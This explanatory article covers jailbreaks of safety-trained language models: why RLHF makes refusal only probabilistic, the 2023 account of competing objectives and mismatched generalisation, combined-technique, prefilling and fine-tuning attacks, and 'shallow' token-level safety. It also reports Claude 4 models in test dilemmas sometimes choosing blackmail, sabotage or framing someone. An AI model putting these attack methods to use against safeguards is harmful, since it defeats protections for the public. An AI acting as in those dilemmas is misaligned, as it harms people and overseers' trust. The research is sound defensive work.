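# Prompt attacks on safety-trained language models and the gaps in regulation they expose

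## How models are trained to refuse, and what a prompt attack is

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. The developers of the most widely used models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for weapon-making instructions or for code to break into a company's network. Users have been finding ways around these refusals since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Many of these methods require no special access or conventional hacking. The user rewords the request or changes the text around it, and the model gives an answer it would otherwise have withheld. This is called a prompt attack, and the input is called a jailbreak. Rewording can work largely because of how developers train models to refuse.

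### From predicting text to turning requests down

Training starts with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers, or weights, that determine its output) until it predicts the text well. The people who wrote that text had many different purposes, and the network picks up all of them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the remaining task as selecting which of the learned behaviors the model should show. For example, a developer wants a model to know about a misconception that half the population holds, but not to assert it to half the people who ask. Dangerous knowledge requires similar selection, because a model that has only been pretrained, on text that includes chemistry textbooks and hacking forums, has no particular tendency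 to withhold it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard method for selecting which answers a model gives. The team, at OpenAI, wanted to turn GPT-3, a plain text predictor, into an assistant, which they named InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts (the texts that users type). The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers, meaning that they continued its training on this much smaller, chosen set. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, on the rankings. Finally, the model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model's weights to make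 high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Only differences between scores matter. If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁)), which is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first is one point higher and 99.75% when it is six points higher. In practice the scores are rough. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and when Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors left out of the training data, the models predicted their preferences about 70% of the time.

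Refusal played a small part in this first version. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training, and told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. They also stopped asking labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because the labellers had to speculate too much about how it would be used. Cybersecurity has the same difficulty today, since a defender and an attacker may ask the same question.

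Developers soon applied the same method to safety training, which trains a model to refuse or limit dangerous answers. Labellers see a dangerous prompt with one answer that complies and one that declines. They prefer the one that declines, which trains the reward model to score refusals highly on similar prompts. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, report that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude had both gone through extensive safety training by the spring of 2023. They cite OpenAI's figure that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, though it still responded to some.

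### The objective and its ideal solution

The mathematics of RLHF shows why one should expect frequencies here and no hard prohibitions. Write *x* for a prompt and *y* for an answer. Let π_ref(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the starting model, the one already fine-tuned on examples, gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and let π be the model in training. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues give, RLHF looks for the π that maximises

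$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of π/π_ref over the trained model's answers. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior becomes more different. The positive number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

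Developers use the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit the reward model's errors. So a developer who wants firmer refusals cannot just drop the penalty and train harder.

The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

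The optimal model π* gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by the total *Z*(*x*), so that the probabilities add up to one. To prove that π* is optimal, the objective for each prompt can be rewritten as β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the divergence between π and π*. Only the divergence depends on π. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presents the same result as a case of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the new evidence.

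Suppose a dangerous prompt has only two possible answers, and the starting model complies 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. If the refusal scores six points higher, which corresponds to near-unanimity among labellers, and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of refusal by e⁶, or about 403. The odds rise from 1:9 to 403:9, and the probability of the harmful answer falls from 90% to 2.2%. Someone who sends the same prompt a hundred times still has an 89% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once. With β at 0.5, the factor is e¹², or about 163,000, and the harmful answer appears about once in 18,000 tries. No positive β reduces its probability to zero, because exp(reward/β) is always positive and a language model gives every string of words some starting probability.

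Repeating the training does not change this. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a derivation for developers who take the trained model as a new starting point and run the procedure again with the same reward. After *k* rounds the ideal solution is the one that a single round would give with β divided by *k*. Two rounds at β = 1 in the example above therefore end at one in 18,000, and ten rounds at something far smaller. (The two routes differ in practice: in the paper's experiments the repeated rounds did better by the true reward than a single round with a low β.)

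A probability of one in a trillion is effectively zero, and the formula alone does not prove that anyone can find a working jailbreak. But the solution holds separately for each prompt, while real training covers only some prompts and relies on the network to generalize to the rest. Suppose that on some unfamiliar wording of the same request, the refusal has an effective lead of one point instead of six. At β = 1, the odds then shift by a factor of only 2.7, and the probability of the harmful answer is back at 77%. An attacker who controls the wording is in effect searching for prompts like that one. Wei and colleagues attribute such prompts to conflicts between a model's training goals and to gaps in what safety training covers. Later researchers found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer.

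### What has changed since

By 2026, almost all leading developers have changed or added to the InstructGPT recipe. Some of the changes are shortcuts. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, which let them train directly on the human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Other changes affect who judges the answers. A developer can write a rubric of principles and have a language model compare answers for qualities such as harmlessness, instead of paying people to compare every pair, so that humans supply little besides the rubric.

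A model can also be trained to reason explicitly about whether a request is safe before it responds, a method called "deliberative alignment". Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, describe OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose training combines this method with RLHF and a ranking of instructions by their source.

The basic picture still holds fairly well for these methods. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same objective and the same solution for human preferences and for rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a sum is correct. Only the source of *r* differs. Using AI judges or written principles also changes only the reward. When a model reasons about policy before answering, *y* is longer because it includes the reasoning. This reasoning may well catch disguised requests that a quick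 reply would have let through, but it is still sampled from a probability distribution and ends in a refusal with some probability below one. Real algorithms only approximate the ideal solution, so the formula is best read as a description of what training aims at. Even a developer who achieved that aim exactly would have made dangerous answers rare without removing the model's ability to produce them.

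### Jailbreaks and the attacks that resemble them

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer meant it to withhold. Wei and colleagues give a testable definition. Given a prompt *P* that asks for something the model was trained to refuse, the attacker submits a modified prompt *P′* and succeeds if the reply is an on-topic answer to *P*. The attacker uses an ordinary chat window and cannot see the weights or training data, or edit earlier messages or the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). The attacker can read the replies and try again.

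They sort the results into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, such as when the model has misunderstood a garbled request. Researchers usually use counts like these to calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. An attack that gets answers to 30 out of 40 requests has a rate of 75%. Wei and colleagues did not grade whether the answers were correct, although they remark that many looked informative and accurate. Their rates therefore measure how often refusals fail, but give little indication of how much damage the answers could do.

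People often confuse jailbreaks with other attacks, such as prompt injection, that need quite different defences. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. An attacker plants instructions in material the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. For example, an assistant summarising an inbox might read a message containing an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The user has asked for nothing improper, so refusing dangerous requests from users does not help.

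A fine-tuning attack changes the model itself. The attacker trains the model further on new examples until it stops refusing, which requires either the weights or a developer's service that lets customers train their own versions. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards around it. To get a closed model's weights, an attacker would have to steal them, but would then not need a clever prompt. Preventing such theft is a matter of ordinary computer security, involving servers, passwords and staff.

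Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a statement about the return to service of its model Claude Fable 5, distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour and little else, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours with one technique. There is no common threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. Researchers set one for each study, typically as a share of the harmful requests in one domain, so a reader comparing two studies should check their thresholds first. Anthropic points out in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks that a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack that needs several. Somebody with a narrow jailbreak gets help with one step and has to manage the others alone. This is usually reassuring, though less so if that one step was where the attacker was stuck.

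### The model and the system around it

So far "the model" has meant the network alone. What a customer uses is a larger system, and developers count on the rest of it. For Fable 5, Anthropic names four layers of safeguards:

- safety training, inside the model;
- classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that screen inputs or outputs and can block them;
- access controls, which determine who may use which version;
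- offline monitoring, in which the company looks through past use for signs of abuse.

Other safeguards rely on people. In an earlier safeguards report, Anthropic described manually vetting the customers allowed to use a model without its classifiers, paying outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and hiring contractors to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. It also kept a set of rapid responses ready. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists measures similar to Anthropic's: model alignment, blocking safeguards, monitoring, and sandboxing, which means running a model in a sealed-off computing environment.

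A model can fail without the whole system failing, as when a prompt gets past the safety training but a classifier blocks the answer. In principle, the system can also fail before the model receives a prompt, as when a criminal uses stolen credentials to log in as a vetted customer who is not subject to classifiers.

A test result therefore means little unless one knows which layers were switched on. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations and found some in which Claude may have reached the internet. The company explained that the models had run with their safety training but without the usual classifiers and monitoring. It sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety training too. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's biological safeguards, it requested a similar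 arrangement. OpenAI provided helpful-only variants and switched off individual defences so that the testers could probe the parts one at a time. This is a sensible way to find a weak component, but it does not show how likely an attack is to break the product that the public uses.

The same ambiguity contributes to public disputes. Shortly after Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a hacker announced a prompt-based jailbreak of it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak and cited its classifiers and extensive testing, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

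Anthropic also holds that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. If so, every release leaves some weakness in place, and someone must decide how much resistance is enough and who must act when it fails. Developers have mostly decided for themselves how much is enough. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI was rewriting that document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When Fable 5 was jailbroken, both the government and the developer acted. According to a commentary by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026), US officials heard within days of the launch that researchers at Amazon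 and elsewhere had jailbroken the model, and the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it, the first time the government had used such powers on an AI model. Anthropic cut off public access altogether. The company and the government had no agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak must be before a government steps in, and the severity of this one remained in dispute.

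## The 2023 study of why safety training fails

By the summer of 2023, users had been sharing jailbreaks on social media for more than half a year, most of them found by trial and error. That July, Wei and colleagues, three computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, published the first systematic explanation of why jailbreaks work. They proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and that both result from how developers build the models. They then designed new attacks to exploit these two weaknesses. If their explanation was right, these attacks should work better than the ones users had found.

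### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Safety training can fail because a model has competing objectives. Its developer trains it to predict text, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. These goals do not conflict on most prompts, but an attacker can write a prompt on which refusing would mean ignoring an innocent-looking instruction or producing a kind of text that is very rare in the pretraining data. Training has penalised both, and the penalties can outweigh the reward for refusing.

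If training rewards a model for helping much more often than for refusing harmful requests, its tendency to help can override its safety training. An attacker can exploit this by asking for a series of harmless things, arranged so that the model can withhold the harmful material only by breaking off an answer it has already begun. Pretraining also favours continuing the answer, because ordinary text that opens willingly seldom turns into a refusal.

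Mismatched generalisation occurs because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model therefore learns to understand some forms of input for which its safety training contained no refusals, and it may follow a dangerous request in such a form like any other instruction. Similarly, a museum guard who learned the rule against umbrellas from photographs of long black ones might recognise a small yellow folding umbrella but not connect it with the rule. A human guard would probably make the connection eventually, but a network may not, because its training adjusted it only on the examples it had.

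The two problems need different fixes. When objectives compete, the developer has to make the model prioritize refusal, and showing it more forms of input would do little. When safety training doesn't cover some kinds of input, the training data has to become more varied, because a bigger reward for refusing familiar requests achieves nothing. Many real attacks exploit both weaknesses at once, as the strongest ones in the study did.

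### Results on the models of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. All three dated from March or April 2023, and newer models have since replaced them, so the percentages don't describe current models.

The researchers' main set of 32 requests ranged from offensive jokes to weapons. They took all 16 examples of harmful prompts in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and adapted another 16 from Anthropic's records of people deliberately attacking its models. The developers had used such examples to guide their safety training, so these requests were a hard test for an attack.

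The researchers also built a second set of requests to check that the attacks did not work only on those 32. They had GPT-4 generate 500 candidates, removed near-duplicates, which left 338, and then removed every request that GPT-4 or Claude would answer without a jailbreak. They did not look at the remaining 317 until they had collected their data.

The researchers labelled the answers by hand, including 2,970 in the first round. An answer counted as a success only if it was both harmful and on topic. If a model declined the harmful part of a prompt and answered the rest, they counted that as a refusal. They set the models to choose the most likely next word every time, so the rates do not reflect repeated tries at the same request. The best attacks remained effective when rerun with ordinary random sampling.

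The shares of harmful answers on the 32 requests were as follows. The single-technique rows exclude the control versions and the attacks that combine the two weaknesses.

| Class of attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request sent unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| One technique, exploiting competing objectives | 22–34% | 0–25% |
| One technique, exploiting mismatched generalisation | 9–44% | 0–59% |
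| Popular role-play attacks from a public website | 0–75% | 0–9% |
| Best combination of techniques | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The best combinations did about as well on the 317 unseen requests, at 93% for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude. So the attacks designed from the explanation beat the popular ones, but on GPT-4 their advantage came from combining techniques. No single technique did as well there as the best role-play attack, which was also a combination.

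The control experiments give better evidence for the explanation. The researchers kept the form of an attack but replaced the element meant to make it succeed. On GPT-4, the success rate of one attack based on competing objectives fell from 22% to 6%, and that of another fell from 25% to zero. Making a prompt longer or stranger was evidently not enough. The evidence for mismatched generalisation is less direct, because it depends on what the safety training left out, and neither company had published its training data. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly because the models were closed. They shared their results with both companies before publication and withheld the exact prompts for the strongest attacks.

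Training a model against a known attack can help block it, as Claude's results on role play show. Anthropic had apparently taught Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and three of the four popular role-play attacks failed on all 32 requests. The fourth worked on 9% of them. But under these attacks Claude also refused a harmless control question whose answer was a unicorn, and other attack techniques still worked.

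### Why a larger model might not be a safer one

Wei and colleagues argued, separately for each failure mode, that making models larger and training them on more data would not solve the problem.

Wei and colleagues wrote that competing objectives probably stem from what training optimises. The objective that OpenAI used for InstructGPT includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model and a term that rewards continued accuracy on pretraining text. Both remain in place at any model size, so the model always trades safety against them to some extent. They suggested that developers might have to abandon pretraining followed by fine-tuning, and bring human values into pretraining itself.

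Mismatched generalisation might get worse as models get larger. A larger model can understand more forms of input, and safety training has to cover each of them and their combinations. The study's example was disguised text that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read. Its answers to that attack were unclear 91% of the time and harmful 3% of the time. GPT-4 could read the text and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests.

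They concluded from this that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called "safety-capability parity". A filter that cannot decode a disguised request cannot detect that it is dangerous, and human labellers have the same trouble. They also expected attackers to use capable models against those models' own safeguards. Two of the attacks in the study already relied partly on a language model.

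The argument from the training objective is too strong. The objective rules out perfect refusal, but it does not determine how often a conflict between goals leads to a harmful answer. A developer can still make harmful answers rare by including such conflicts in the training data and heavily rewarding refusal, as Anthropic did with role play. The evidence on model size is also mixed. The role-play attack that worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 had worked on 97% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-4 had both more capability and more safety training, so comparing the two models cannot separate the effects. The comparison does support the more modest claim that a more capable model is vulnerable to different attacks.

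Both failure modes have nevertheless appeared in later models. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both in Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Refusing conflicted with producing coherent text, and safety tuning on some categories of input mostly failed to carry over to others. Researchers still use the 2023 terms to classify attacks, for instance in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting jailbreaks.

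Experiments with no attacker give some support to the premise that safety generalises less widely than ability. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) describes training "students" to imitate either a safe teacher or an unsafe one in two settings, steering a simulated quadcopter and using a language model to handle customer records. The students learned the training tasks about equally well from both teachers, and on the quadcopter the training error was 0.1 with either. But carrying the behaviour over to new tasks was considerably harder with the safe teacher. This suggests that the gap doesn't exist only because developers put too little effort into safety data, although navigation and customer records are very different from questions about weapons.

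Developers have partly taken up the suggestion about pretraining. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains the model on synthetic documents discussing its Model Spec, the statement of how it should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. This changes the starting point from which the penalty is measured, so moving towards the desired behaviour may incur a smaller penalty. However, the reported gains concern the model's own misconduct and provide little evidence about its response to hostile prompts.

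The forecast about models attacking safeguards has come true, and one of the attackers is a developer testing its own safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and hundreds of people had taken part in Anthropic's. The company built an automated system, compared it with bounties on its biological classifiers, and marked the goal complete in October.

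It is harder to judge whether parity is necessary. A filter must recognise a dangerous request in every form it lets through, but a developer can have a weaker filter block whatever it cannot read. This would also block some unusual but legitimate inputs. Wei and colleagues did not test this option. It would address their objection about unreadable text, but it would not catch requests whose danger only a more capable model could work out.

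### The April 2026 study of combined attacks

In 2023, the most effective attacks on models that answered straight away combined techniques. In April 2026, Shida and colleagues at Aladdin Security asked whether such combinations would also defeat gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety before it answers. They hypothesised, as a version of mismatched generalisation, that a model trained against techniques one at a time might resist each of them alone but fail when they are combined.

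The researchers wrote ten prompts in each of seven categories, including malware, fraud and illegal drugs, and judged the answers using both automated criteria and human review. The attack success rate rose from 14.3% with a single technique to 71.4% with three combined.

These figures seem to rest on seven outcomes, one per category, rather than on 70 prompts. They are exactly one seventh and five sevenths, and the paper's breakdown gives them as counts of successful categories. A change in one category would therefore move the result by 14 percentage points. The paper does not state how many of the ten prompts had to succeed for a category to count. It also reports only one of the three techniques on its own, which is weak support for the claim that the model resists each one individually.

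Shida and colleagues attribute the increase to overload, arguing that several demanding tasks in one prompt use up the reasoning that the model would otherwise devote to checking safety. If so, adding techniques should generally make an attack more effective, yet one pair reached the same five categories as all three together. The experiment also did not measure how much of the model's reasoning went into safety. It is equally plausible that this pair produced a kind of prompt that safety training had not covered, however demanding it was. The study shows that combined attacks could still work on this fairly small model despite its training to reason about safety, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often they work.

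### Whether reinforcement learning removes an ability

Shida and colleagues also give a deeper reason for such failures, arguing that reinforcement learning gives a model no new abilities and only changes how likely it is to use the ones it has. If so, the ability to write harmful answers would survive safety training and could reappear when the model receives an unfamiliar prompt.

The idea comes from research on mathematics and programming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in which a computer checked the answers. It used a measure called pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of a model's *k* tries is correct. The trained models did better with a single try, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics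 benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 tries.

Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics questions, the untrained model had solved 25 of the hardest, and for 24 of those it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning.

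*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small mathematics model. After training, the model's most likely answer was correct on 29 problems it had previously got wrong. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. But in one experiment, 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper treats as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

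Other researchers dispute that reinforcement learning is limited to redistribution. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, calls the question a central debate and cites evidence that long enough training can produce strategies absent from the starting model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the usual limit to the lack of a successful attempt to reward when a model never solves a problem. Shida and colleagues cite *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) in support of redistribution, although that paper concludes that the training does promote correct reasoning.

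None of these experiments involved refusals. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) comes closer because it argues that RLHF itself amplifies existing abilities rather than creating new ones. But its proof depends on counting a model as able to answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability above zero, a standard that every language model already meets for every question.

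The opposite question is whether safety training removes an ability. Jailbreaks are the best evidence that it doesn't, because a model that gives an accurate harmful answer after a change of wording had not lost the knowledge. The mathematics research complicates this slightly. Yue and colleagues found that trained models could not solve some problems within 256 tries that untrained models could, so redistribution can evidently make an answer unobtainable in practice. Shida and colleagues are probably right that harmful abilities survive safety training, but it does not follow that refusals will fail on unfamiliar prompts. How broadly a model refuses depends on what it learned to associate with refusal, which can be found out only by testing.

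### Safety training that generalises, and its limits

Anthropic has run such tests on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude works on its own with software tools and could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Models in the Claude 4 family had sometimes done so. The team attributes this largely to the fact that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. This resembles mismatched generalisation, but without an attacker exploiting it.

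The team first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas much like the test, in all of which the model behaved well. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, it fell to about 3%, and with more such data to about 1%. The team then tried a quite different set of examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material matched the result from 85 million tokens of dilemmas that the model itself faced, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

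The way the team wrote the answers made a large difference. Misconduct rose to 19% when they skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles Claude should follow. In another experiment, they added descriptions of tools to training conversations that mostly contained harmful requests or jailbreak attempts. The model never needed the tools, but its scores on the dilemmas improved faster.

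These results count against the most pessimistic reading of the 2023 study. Safety training can generalize to situations quite unlike its examples, especially if the examples include reasons. The results do not show that it can withstand a hostile user. Kutasov and colleagues reported an average of Claude's behavior across dilemmas that the testers had fixed in advance. An attacker keeps changing the prompt until something works, so a low average is only limited reassurance. The team distinguishes the two problems, and considers it sensible to train directly on a narrow weakness such as susceptibility to a specific jailbreak.

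Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This need not contradict the earlier results, which came from the best of many training methods. Like those results, Lindsey's assessment concerns Claude's own conduct more than its resistance to misuse.

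In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, including compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent could train its target model for about half an hour on a single processor. Across the ten failures, the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. So a fix for a known weakness can carry over to larger models, which the 2023 argument about scale gave little reason to expect. Anthropic notes in its summary that the team did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers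 now produce much of a model's capability.

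## The finding that safety training is only a few tokens deep

An attack success rate counts whole answers, so it doesn't show where in an answer safety training has its effect. In June 2024 a team from Princeton University and Google DeepMind compared models with and without safety training on harmful answers, token by token, and found that most of the difference lay in the first few tokens.

### How a model writes an answer

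A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt *x* and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *y* of *T* tokens is therefore a product:

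$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here *y*₍<*t*₎ stands for the tokens before position *t*. The procedure has no separate step for deciding whether to refuse. A refusal is a sequence of tokens that starts with something like "I cannot", and the rest tends to follow because text with that opening usually continues as a refusal.

### The measurement and its controls

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Each comes in a base version, fresh from pretraining, and a chat version with safety training. The team took 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to them. They then fed each answer to both versions of a model, one token at a time, and at each position *k* computed

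$$D_k=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big]$$

This is the same divergence that RLHF uses as a penalty, applied to the choice of a single next token. If safety training had made the chat model less likely to produce harmful content at every point in the answer, *D*ₖ would stay high throughout. In both models it was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. The researchers called this shallow safety alignment.

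The curve is weak evidence by itself. Qi and colleagues mention earlier work, unrelated to safety, in which the differences between chat models and base models also shrank as the text grew longer. A longer text limits what can sensibly come next, for either model. Two controls provide stronger evidence.

The team first tested how much of a refusal depends on safety training once it has begun. Llama's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. The researchers started the base models' answers with openings like these and let the models continue. Without these openings, the base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma). With them, the rates dropped to between 1% and 16%, depending on the wording. The base models could evidently already continue a refusal, which fits well with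 Shida and colleagues' argument that safety training merely makes existing refusal patterns more likely.

In the second control, the researchers instead supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer to Llama's chat version, which almost never produces them itself. The model then answered 42.1% of requests harmfully after five supplied tokens, 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after forty. GPT-4 rated the answers on a five-point scale, and only the highest score counted as harmful. Forty tokens therefore brought the chat model most of the way back to the base model's 68.6%, although the comparison is rough because the base model received no supplied tokens.

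### Why the opening matters so much

A hypothetical example shows what shallow training implies. Suppose a model opens compliantly on 1% of dangerous requests and, after a compliant opening, continues harmfully 95% of the time. If answers that open with a refusal never turn harmful, then 0.95% of answers to dangerous requests are harmful (0.01 × 0.95). If some input raises compliant openings to 80%, harmful answers rise to 76%, even though the model is no more likely than before to continue harmfully after a compliant opening.

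Suppose next that a developer trains a second model to recover from a bad start, so that it continues harmfully only 5% of the time. The same input now produces harm in 4% of answers, and without an attack the rate is 0.05%. On a routine safety test of 330 requests, the first model would give about three harmful answers on average, and the second would probably give none. A developer could easily dismiss this as noise, so the test can miss most of the difference between the models.

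Qi and colleagues used this finding to connect several attacks that researchers had treated separately. An attacker who runs an open-weight model can write the start of its answer. Some closed services allowed this too, and in 2024 Anthropic offered it as a way to steer Claude. An attacker with only a chat window can look for input that makes a compliant opening more likely. An attacker who can make the sampling more random can ask repeatedly until an answer happens to start differently.

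Fine-tuning attacks show the same pattern. Training Llama's chat version on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and its probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. If safety training mainly affects those tokens, a small amount of further training can undo it.

### Two explanations of why training stays near the start

Qi and colleagues gave an informal explanation for why safety training is so shallow. People who write example answers for training do not write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from answers it has written itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from. Two later papers looked for the cause in the mathematics of training.

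In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (November 2025), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues proposed two reasons why the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that training makes to the network's weights, concentrates on early tokens. First, an early token depends on little preceding text, so the training signal reaches the relevant weights directly, whereas the signal from a late token weakens over a long context. Second, early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive adjustments from many positions, while those behind a late token receive them mainly from its own. Later parts of the answer end up undertrained and keep the base model's preferences.

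To find such places, the team looked for "base-favored tokens", to which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The team then lowered the probability of these tokens as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text. With four harmful tokens supplied at the start, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and scores on most tests of general ability changed by a point or two. The intervention also increased divergence from the base model, from about 1.8 to 10 at the start of an answer and from 0.5 to 6 later on.

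This is good evidence that closeness to the base model leaves a model open to attack, but it does little to explain how the closeness arose. The proposed mechanism rests on the assumption that the signal weakens with position in any training that sums a loss over tokens. Position alone can't be the reason, because pretraining also sums a loss over tokens and still teaches models to write well deep into a text.

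In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (June 2026), Lyu, Cai and colleagues attribute the shallowness of safety training to an ability the base model already has, which they call autoregressive consistency. Once an answer is under way, the model continues it in the same vein with high confidence. They prove that, given this ability, training on example refusals or directly on preferences between answers stays shallow.

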